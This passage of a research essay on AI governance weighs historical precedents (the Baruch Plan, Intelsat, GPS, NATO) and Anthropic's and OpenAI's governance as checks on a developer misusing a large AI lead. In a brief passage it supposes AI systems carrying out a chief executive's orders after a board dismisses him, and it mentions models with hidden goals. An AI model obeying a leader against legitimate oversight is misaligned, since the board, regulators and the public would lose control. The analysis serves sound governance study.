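A fairer American offer would probably have failed as well. By the end of August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Support for a fairer offer was also weak in the United States. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Truman had been willing to consider cooperation, but the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a book by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko suggests that cooperating after the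 spy scandals would have been political suicide.

By the middle of 1946, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the other members understood as a veto. The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks and tested two at Bikini that summer.

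The Soviets could infer very little about American intentions from the Baruch Plan. A government that wanted to dominate them could have made the same offer, learned where their facilities were and then found a reason to withdraw. An early halt to bomb production would have been more convincing, because a government hoping to dominate would have given up more by halting than an honest one would. But an honest American government also had reason to avoid a halt, since it could not tell whether the Soviets were catching up.

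A deeper difficulty with inspection was that a system thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to attack. The Soviets would have felt safer with a more limited system, but it would have left the Americans unsure whether the Soviets were complying. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied both sides.

### How different AI is

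*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many critics think the two technologies are too different for this to be useful. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, it would be harder for inspectors to detect, private companies do most of the development, and people disagree much more about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz agrees that governments can't simply copy nuclear institutions, but thinks the history is still useful for its concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals that governments took seriously.

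The Baruch Plan is one warning against relying on a lead to secure an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that rivals are unlikely to see an agreement as fair if it preserves one country's advantage. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, only after each had become vulnerable to the other. If a country gains a large AI lead and hopes to use it to negotiate a settlement, the lead itself may make the settlement harder to reach.

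Ord, whom Hatz also reviews, is more concerned about secrecy. Spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, so Ord expects rivals to stay close behind any secret AI project, leaving it little time for safety research at the end. AI may be even harder to protect than the bomb. After its spies stole bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model.

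For judging a leader's intentions, the biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is what they can do. Bombs can destroy cities but are little help in governing a country, and the Harmon panel expected Soviet leaders to keep control of their people even after an attack on about 70 cities. A developer with very capable AI might be able to use it to run an occupied country, watch its people and replace workers who refused to cooperate. If so, an aggressive developer might overcome the practical obstacles that would have stopped an aggressive United States.

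Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little strategic benefit once a country can survive an attack and strike back. They see no similar limit for AI, so a rival that had nearly caught up might still not be safe.

We also can't learn from the monopoly whether a lead in AI would prevent accidents. An AI developer might need years of extra time to learn how to control its systems, but the United States did not need that time for bombs and reactors, because they don't adapt or act on their own.

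Finally, the American monopoly is a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. With a different president or a worse crisis over Berlin, the monopoly might have ended in war, and people would now cite it as a reason never to permit a large lead.

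## When has a technological leader bound itself to share control?

The Baruch Plan failed, but in other fields the United States has accepted limits it could have refused. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) explains why a dominant state might do this.

A state that has just won a major war has suddenly gained a lot of power. It can dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to build an order they will willingly support. Weaker states will support the order only if they believe the winner won't dominate or abandon them. To gain their support, the winner joins institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return the others accept rules that favour it. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. The main example is the United States, which between 1944 and 1951 led the founding of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic institutions and NATO.

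According to Ikenberry, a large gap in power makes this bargain easier, because the winner has more to offer and the others have more to fear. Democracies are also better at it, since their commitments are harder to undo. The winner agrees because it expects its advantage to shrink and wants rules that will still favour it afterwards. An AI developer may lack this motive if it expects its systems to speed up its own research, because it may then expect its lead to grow and could get better terms by waiting.

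Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interests, doubt that such limits work. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller doubted that institutions bind strong states at all, because an institution controlled by a strong state can bind only the weak, and one that no strong state controls can't bind the strong. He thought America's allies stayed loyal after the Cold War because they trusted its intentions. Glaser (2019) argues that a powerful state can't effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high enough.

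In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters with Nau and Schweller, the political scientist Robert Jervis concedes that an institution won't stop a major power at the moment of decision. But the institution may already have changed what that power wants and can do. For example, armies neglected chemical weapons between the world wars, so they were less attractive to leaders during the Second World War. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, in large part because NATO met many of its needs for security and status.

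Jervis also mentions habit and the gradual spread of shared values, but these would probably be too slow to restrain an AI developer whose lead grew within months. The point about capabilities is more useful, because a developer that had never built an AI willing to help with a coup would at least need time to build one.

### Why the United States shared its satellites

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, resembles an AI project more than a military alliance does, because its members were developing a new and mainly commercial technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its early history. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States had a substantial lead in communications satellites. In the summer of 1960, AT&T, which handled almost all American international telephone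 calls, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system.

The government didn't want AT&T to own such a system. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little reason to serve poor countries, which the government hoped to win over in the Cold War. AT&T was also working on satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations. The armed forces preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because troops could use simpler and perhaps portable ground stations with them.

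In 1962, Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global satellite communications system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers owned half of Comsat and the general public owned the other half, and the president appointed 3 of its 15 directors. The United States committed itself to this approach before consulting any foreign government and without much pressure from abroad. But AT&T did not volunteer to share anything. Intelsat, the resulting system, is therefore an example of a state both limiting itself and refusing to let a private company take a lead.

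### The interim agreement of 1964

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and in August 1964 signed an interim agreement with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave each member a quota that determined its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

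The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, so the United States had to get those votes from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree.

If members disagreed for 60 days about the budget, contracts or launches for the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes. Those three countries held exactly that many, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

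The partners could never outvote the United States. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes in total, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion, so the American share of 61 percent could fall no lower than 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). The United States could no longer make big decisions alone, but it could still veto any of them.

Comsat managed the system and also represented the United States on the committee that supervised the manager, a conflict of interest. The partners had some protection. The committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, and its members could inspect Comsat's cost records. Partners could nominate technicians to help assess designs, although Comsat had to agree to them. Partners could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts in the system without paying royalties, so they learned about the technology as well as buying a service.

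### How the American share fell

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the terms were temporary. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position later. The Americans accepted this because they cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use.

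The agreement set a date for talks but no expiry date for the interim terms. Those terms stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, so the United States could have stalled. According to Forethought, US negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The conference opened on time in February 1969. The permanent terms came into force in February 1973, three years later than the members had planned.

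Those terms, set out in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took away the American veto. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the new board. A major decision needed support either from at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or from all but three governors, regardless of how many votes the supporters held. With 40 percent, the United States could block the first route on its own but not the second.

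Comsat's management contract was to end after six years, when an international staff would take over. Members could also set up separate systems after consulting Intelsat, which could only make recommendations.

Comsat's ownership share followed its use of the system and kept falling. It was 23 percent in 1985, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, and 19 percent in 1996, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. In 1985 the United States was still at one end of roughly half of Intelsat's traffic, or about a quarter of the use, since every call has two ends.

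### What the United States gained, and why it kept its word

Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, while the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed tiny. The United States got the type of satellite it wanted, and American companies built the early ones. The United States needed some foreign help in any case, because other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory, and poorer countries had an equal vote in the body that allocated radio frequencies.

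The United States therefore had good selfish reasons to share, so its conduct is weak evidence of benevolence. This makes the case more useful as a model, because an arrangement that suits a selfish leader doesn't require anyone to judge the leader's character.

The concessions of 1973 are harder for realists to explain, since Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979. The United States could probably have held out for better terms. But it had created Intelsat largely for prestige, and it would have lost much of that prestige by breaking a promise to its partners.

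The stakes were also fairly low. Armed forces had their own satellites, and the permanent treaty exempted systems built solely for national security. The United States never had to choose between Intelsat and a vital interest, so the case doesn't test Glaser's claim about high stakes.

Intelsat's later history fits the realist view better, because the arrangement lasted more than 35 years but ended soon after American interest in it faded. In 1984, President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. After the Cold War, winning over poor countries mattered less to Washington, and private satellites and fibre-optic cables were taking Intelsat's customers. A Senate report argued that no competitor in such a market should have the advantages of an intergovernmental body. Congress ordered Intelsat's privatisation in 2000, as *Communication Breakdown?* recounts, and the process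 began the next year.

### Applying the model to AI

Forethought presents Intelsat as an alternative to the usual models for an international AI project, which are the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. It recommends starting with a few allies, because Intelsat's founders went from an American law to a signed agreement in only two years. Weighted votes could let the United States keep primary control while giving its allies a real say over major decisions. Postponing the hardest questions would save time, which matters if AGI is only a few years away.

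The report also lists differences between AGI and communications satellites. AGI would have far more important military uses, so the United States might be less willing to share it. Governments had spent decades regulating telecommunications, whereas private companies lead AI development and own most of the chips. But the benefits of AGI could be so large that even a small share would be worth having. American developers also depend on chips from TSMC in Taiwan and machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which gives allies more bargaining power than they had in the 1960s.

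A more detailed proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, would give the United States 52 percent of the votes and require a two-thirds majority for major decisions. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Its author says the specifics are almost certainly wrong and has become more hesitant about the whole idea.

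Renegotiating five years after AGI looks like a serious weakness, because the leader might by then be so strong that it no longer needed its partners' agreement. Intelsat's partners could wait because they expected the leader to get relatively weaker. The Intelsat report leaves open whether members could enforce their commitments against a partner with a decisive strategic advantage, and Intelsat's history doesn't show whether they could. Settling the permanent terms before AGI would be safer, although the United States would then have less reason to sign.

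### GPS and Galileo

The United States took a different approach with the Global Positioning System (GPS), the navigation satellites run by its military. It offered a free civilian signal to the whole world but gave other countries no vote on how to run the system. The military also added errors to that signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so civilian receivers were accurate only to within about 100 metres.

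In 1996, President Clinton's administration said it intended to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years. Clinton ended the practice early, in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold. But he also announced that the United States could now deny the signal in a particular region if its security was at stake, so foreign users still had to trust the US government not to cut them off.

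The European Union built its own civilian system, Galileo, rather than rely on that trust. The European Commission proposed it in 1999, European ministers released the main development funds in March 2002 despite American objections, and it began offering services in 2016. Europe also wanted work for its space industry, so distrust wasn't its only motive.

The United States has not brought back Selective Availability, and in 2007 it announced that it would buy new satellites without that feature. This was a stronger commitment than Clinton's announcement, because a later president could not switch the errors back on in satellites that lacked the equipment. The 2007 announcement came five years after Europe decided to build Galileo. The United States could still jam signals in a war.

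Voting rights may not fully explain why Europe joined Intelsat, where it had a vote, but built Galileo rather than rely on GPS, where it had none. Europe's abilities had also changed, since it could not have built its own satellite system in 1964 but could by 2002. The two cases suggest that followers will accept a leader's restraint when they have no alternative, and that once they have one, the leader needs to offer more than good behaviour.

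### Which terms recur

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created NATO, shares several features with Intelsat that GPS lacked.

| | NATO | Intelsat | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the leader bound itself | 1949, while it still had the only atomic bombs | 1964, before the first launch | Never by a shared treaty |
| What partners received | A promise of mutual defence | Service, profits, technical information and votes | A free signal |
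| Renegotiation | A review after ten years if any member asked | A report on permanent terms due by 1969 | None |
| Exit | One year's notice, after the first 20 years | Three months' notice | Build another system |

Two successful examples are too few to show which of these terms mattered most. Binding early probably mattered a lot, since the United States made both commitments when it had a large advantage but still wanted something from its partners. Sharing benefits gave the partners a reason to stay, but the GPS case suggests that benefits alone don't reassure people who have no control over those benefits.

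A right to leave matters only if partners have a good alternative or can take something valuable with them. Intelsat's members had a legal right to withdraw from the start, but for years they had no launchers of their own, and from 1965 the US government prohibited launches of rival communications satellites from its territory. Leaving would therefore have hurt them far more than it would have hurt the United States.

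America's partners in AI have more bargaining power while American developers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. They would lose much of that power if the United States built its own supply chain or acquired enough chips to develop AGI. Partners that want a share of control need to ask for it before then.

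## Can a company's governance hold its leaders to their purpose?

In most companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders usually want profit, so they have little reason to stop a chief executive who misuses power profitably. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed this arrangement so that people who are meant to put the mission first choose most or all of the directors. If the change works, it gives outsiders an institutional check to rely on besides the leaders' character, because somebody can remove the leaders against their will.

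Whether a company's governance can hold its leaders to their purpose depends partly on who can elect and remove directors, who can change the rules, and who can sue if the company ignores its purpose.

### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, the directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

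This duty is a weak check. Delaware law, which governs both companies, doesn't fix how much weight directors must give each interest. Courts accept a director's decision if it is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. The people the purpose is meant to protect can't sue to enforce it. Only stockholders can, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investors in a company as big as Anthropic could meet that requirement, but most presumably bought their shares to make money.

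Companies can also change their purpose or drop it. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's purpose in 2021 was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version up to 2024 used the current wording. That change looks harmless. Elon Musk's xAI went further and gave up its public benefit corporation status in 2024, the same year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

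Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to stockholders on their public benefit every two years. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a promised annual series and ends with comments from the trust that elects most of the company's directors. Readers learn how the company defines success, but the company is still assessing its own performance.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

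Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its stock comes in five classes, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
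| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The trust has five seats. It is designed to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (interviewed in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

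*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought Dario Amodei was misusing the company's technology, they would have to act through the board. They could replace any of their four directors who disagreed with them, and the new majority could then dismiss Amodei as chief executive. The founders could not stop this with their 50.1 percent of the votes, because those votes don't count in electing the trust's directors.

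The trust has been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the rules at the time, Amodei broke ties as chief executive. So although the trust was entitled to a majority of the board, Amodei could have won a vote that all of the trust's directors opposed, at least on matters where he had no conflict of interest.

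The trustees' independence also has limits. They hold no equity, but in August one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee. But a trustee who might want to work for a company has a reason to avoid antagonising its leaders, and a ban on owning shares doesn't remove that reason.

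The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' special votes as the first extra voting power that Anthropic's leaders have had. These votes protect the company from investors who might want it to spend less on safety. They also make the founders harder to challenge, and the founders are the people most able to misuse a lead.

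This power also has limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no such expiry. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders would then take longer to replace them.

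### Can anyone overrule the trust?

A trust that nobody could overrule might become incompetent or corrupt, with no way to remove it. Anthropic's original design therefore included an override. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that a supermajority of stockholders could use it, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The company can also enforce the trust agreement, as can stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

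Critics thought the override might make the trust useless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Without the exact percentages, outsiders couldn't tell whether two or three large investors would be enough to overrule it.

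By October 2026 the public documents were only a little clearer. loops read the company's certificate of incorporation, its basic legal charter, and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the trust could appoint. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the terms as undisclosed.

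Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. The prospectus's cover summary is compatible with this reading, since it describes a special class of stock that gives employees votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. But the summary doesn't list these matters or state what majority the employees would need, so it doesn't settle whether Mowshowitz is right.

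If he is, the people who can overrule the trust have changed. In June, Fortune (2026) still described a supermajority of investors as able to terminate it. An override held by founders and employees would protect the trust better against investors who wanted faster profits, but less well against a popular chief executive, because the trust could keep its power only if the other founders or the employees took its side.

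This matters more for misuse than for accidents. Employees who worried about an unsafe product might well support the trust, since they and their families would share the danger. They might be less likely to support it if the chief executive offered them a place on the winning side. As AI systems replaced staff, fewer people could also hold the employees' vote.

The prospectus also addresses the case where the trust's share passes to someone who doesn't care about the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. In court, that protection would depend on whether stockholders were willing to enforce it.

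### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board had a stronger legal position in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the whole company, and investors had no vote on the board's members. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

The board couldn't keep Altman out. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that depended on the company surviving. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

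An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, as Stokel-Walker notes, so the episode was not simply a case of safety losing to profit. The directors also explained themselves badly, giving staff only a vague complaint about candour. Some staff might have supported a board with evidence of serious wrongdoing, so a better-prepared board with a better reason might have won.

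The episode still shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if staff and suppliers prefer the chief executive to the board. The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might then have controlled a company with hardly any employees. Work on the technology would probably have continued at Microsoft, outside the non-profit's control.

It also gives future directors a reason to hesitate. Before 2023, a director might have expected that dismissing a chief executive would work because the documents allowed it. Directors now know that the attempt could fail within a week, and that they could lose their seats and leave the chief executive stronger.

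### What the restructuring changed

In late 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have moved control from its non-profit to its for-profit company. It needed money, and some investors could reduce their contributions if it didn't restructure. In April 2025, AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates signed an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. Both had authority over the plan because OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

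OpenAI then agreed to leave the non-profit in control and completed a revised restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

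Delaware's attorney general added a condition stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation also needed at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making major governance changes.

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it money, also tried to stop the change in court. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it before trial, and OpenAI went ahead. The attorneys general accomplished more, since they could demand conditions in return for not objecting. Their motives were also easier to trust than Musk's, because he owned a competing AI company.

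Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have given out grants. She still worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap also makes the company's board harder to replace, because many of the foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves.

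Two directors are in a better position to object. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule him, but only if it learns of the problem. It is less clear who would decide at Anthropic. Frazier has seen nothing in the prospectus that requires management to leave such decisions to the board.

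Neither arrangement suits the danger Cotra described well, in which a company keeps its best system in-house and uses it as a workforce. A power to halt releases doesn't obviously cover a model the company never releases. Anthropic must notify its trust before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but using the model internally may not count as a transfer. A permitting party worried about a large lead should also ask for the power to stop internal use.

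The two companies' arrangements compare as follows.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The trust chooses four of seven and the co-founders choose three | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Stopping a release | The board could, but no rule clearly sends the decision to it | The foundation's safety committee can overrule the chief executive |
| Overruling the mission body | Possibly the co-founders and employees together | No investor can remove the foundation's directors |
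| Enforcing the purpose in court | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Stockholders, and state attorneys general through the foundation |

OpenAI's formal governance looks stronger than Anthropic's, mainly because public officials can enforce the foundation's duties. But the attorneys general could relax their conditions. Fortune quotes one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Anthropic more clearly separates the people who choose its directors from the people who run the company, at least as long as former trustees don't regularly join its staff.

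### The case that these structures don't protect the public

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss is sceptical of all such arrangements. He thinks they are worth encouraging only if they change what companies do and don't destroy more value than they protect, and he doubts that the best-known examples meet either condition.

He first objects that a board seat is only one kind of power. A start-up also needs money, computing power and people who understand the technology, and whoever supplies these can put pressure on the directors. Even directors who care only about the public may give in, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, if the alternative is watching the company fail.

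Weiss also separates conflicts of interest from competence. A company may behave unsafely because its managers prefer profit, or because they don't notice the danger. Independent outsiders are less likely to put profit first but more likely to miss the danger, since they know less about the product than the people who built it. Anthropic's four sitting trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

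This weakness may matter less for misuse. Judging whether a model has dangerous hidden goals takes expertise, but a former head of the Federal Reserve might need less help to recognise that a chief executive was trying to escape government control, as long as somebody told him what was happening.

OpenAI's original structure also capped its first investors' profits at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Weiss argues that such caps have little effect on large technology companies, because they often invest to get early access to technology or to sell computing power to the start-up. Caps can even work against safety, because an investor who can't share in large future gains has less reason to accept a smaller profit now in return for a safer product later.

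Weiss also doesn't think that safety-minded directors need an unusual type of company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and judges rarely second-guess them. This seems right for ordinary spending on tests and safeguards. Directors would find it harder to justify giving up a decisive advantage this way, since shareholders could lose an enormous amount and get nothing in return.

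His last objection is that unusual structures may put off investors and skilled staff, leaving responsible companies unable to compete. Anthropic's experience is evidence against this, at least for the most successful companies. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so its investors can't easily pressure it by threatening to withhold money. But it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and its suppliers may have the influence that its investors have lost.

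OpenAI's history is the best reply to Weiss. Its charitable status didn't save the directors who dismissed Altman, but two years later it gave public officials the authority to keep the non-profit in control and impose new conditions. They would not have had that authority over an ordinary company. A structure can therefore be useful even if the directors are weak, because it gives someone outside the company legal grounds to intervene. The safeguard then depends on those officials, who may be busy, sympathetic to the company or worried about driving it to another state.

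Weiss also asks whether governments should encourage these structures among AI start-ups in general. Anyone deciding whether to permit a large head start faces a narrower question, about one company that may become extremely powerful. Costs that would ruin a small start-up might be quite reasonable as a condition of letting a developer get far ahead.

People also disagree about whether anyone should be able to overrule the guardians. A paper by Fried, which Fortune covered, compares OpenAI's foundation to the independent board that Ben & Jerry's kept to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. That board later took Unilever to court. Fried prefers Anthropic's design because investors could end the trust. This is a sensible protection against bad trustees for investors, but it means that the check may disappear for everyone else when it becomes expensive. Requiring a court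 or public official to approve any override would deal with bad trustees without leaving the decision to people who profit from it.

### Foundations that own ordinary companies

Foundations have controlled large companies for much longer than AI companies have existed. In Denmark they control Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The German engineering company Bosch, like Anthropic, separates voting power from financial ownership. A charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of its capital, while a separate trust with almost no financial stake holds 93 percent of the votes.

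Foundation-owned companies are some evidence against the worry that mission-controlled firms can't compete. In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned ones borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. Foundations may replace managers less often because they are patient, or because they are reluctant to remove people who should go.

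Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's board. Successful companies may find it easier to keep the two boards apart, so the overlap may not cause the worse results. The finding still somewhat supports Aprill's concern about OpenAI's overlapping boards.

Foundations sometimes do use their power. In October 2025, seven directors of Novo Nordisk, including the chair, agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation that controls the company. The foundation had about 28 percent of the shares but 77 percent of the votes. The directors left without a staff revolt. However, the foundation acted because it thought the board had responded too slowly to changes in the market for weight-loss drugs, so it was using its authority in line with its commercial interests. OpenAI's directors,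 by contrast, had tried to remove a chief executive who was making the company more valuable.

Outside enforcement has worked too. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the trust abandoned it. The attorney general was running for governor at the time, and the sale was deeply unpopular in the town of Hershey. A public official may be less eager to confront an AI company that is popular or that the government depends on.

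These foundations are good evidence that a company can prosper for decades without ordinary shareholders in charge. They are much weaker evidence that a foundation would stop a leader with a decisive advantage, because none of them ever had to restrain a company that could overpower a state.

### How strong would the check have to be?

In the earlier example of a lead that halves a 20 percent accident risk, the highest acceptable chance of misuse was about 16 percent. If there is a 25 percent chance that a developer's leaders would try to misuse the lead, the company's governance would have to stop at least 36 percent of such attempts to make the lead acceptable.

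For this check to work, the directors would have to discover the attempt in time, be willing to act, have the legal power to act, and get people to obey them. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the check works 41 percent of the time, the chance of successful misuse falls to about 15 percent, and the developer narrowly passes. If each is 70 percent likely, the check works only 24 percent of the time, the chance of misuse is 19 percent, and the developer fails. Better legal documents mostly improve the chance that the directors have the legal power to act, which is already the highest of the four at both companies.

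A large lead would change the last one most. OpenAI's board lost in 2023 because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them. If AI systems did most of the work, the staff's threat to leave would be weaker, and a board might find it easier to dismiss a popular chief executive. But the chief executive might also be able to ignore the dismissal. A board's vote normally takes effect because employees, banks and security guards accept it and take instructions from someone else. With an AI workforce, it would take effect only if the AI systems also accepted it and took instructions from the new leader.

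## What can outsiders check, and have developers kept their promises?

A board can stop its chief executive from misusing a lead only if it finds out in time. In the earlier example, the directors had an 80 percent chance of discovering an attempt, and the developer narrowly passed the test with a 15 percent chance of successful misuse. If the directors had only a 40 percent chance of discovering an attempt, the chance of successful misuse would rise to 20 percent and the developer would fail. With a 95 percent chance of discovery, it would fall to 13 percent. Governments, rivals and the public would find misuse even harder to discover, because they see less of the company than its directors do.

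### Which kinds of openness help

A developer can be open about who runs it, what its models can do, how to build them, or how it makes them safe. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judges each kind of openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem, which is mainly about accidents, is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The political problem, which is mainly about misuse, is how to get the people who control those systems to use them for the common good.

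| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to race | Little | Generally welcome |
| Safety methods | Others can use and criticise them | They may reveal how to build more capable systems | Good if little else leaks |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments can prepare or step in | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
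| Science and code | A small group is less likely to keep all the benefits | The leader loses its time for safety work | Costly late in a race, less so early |

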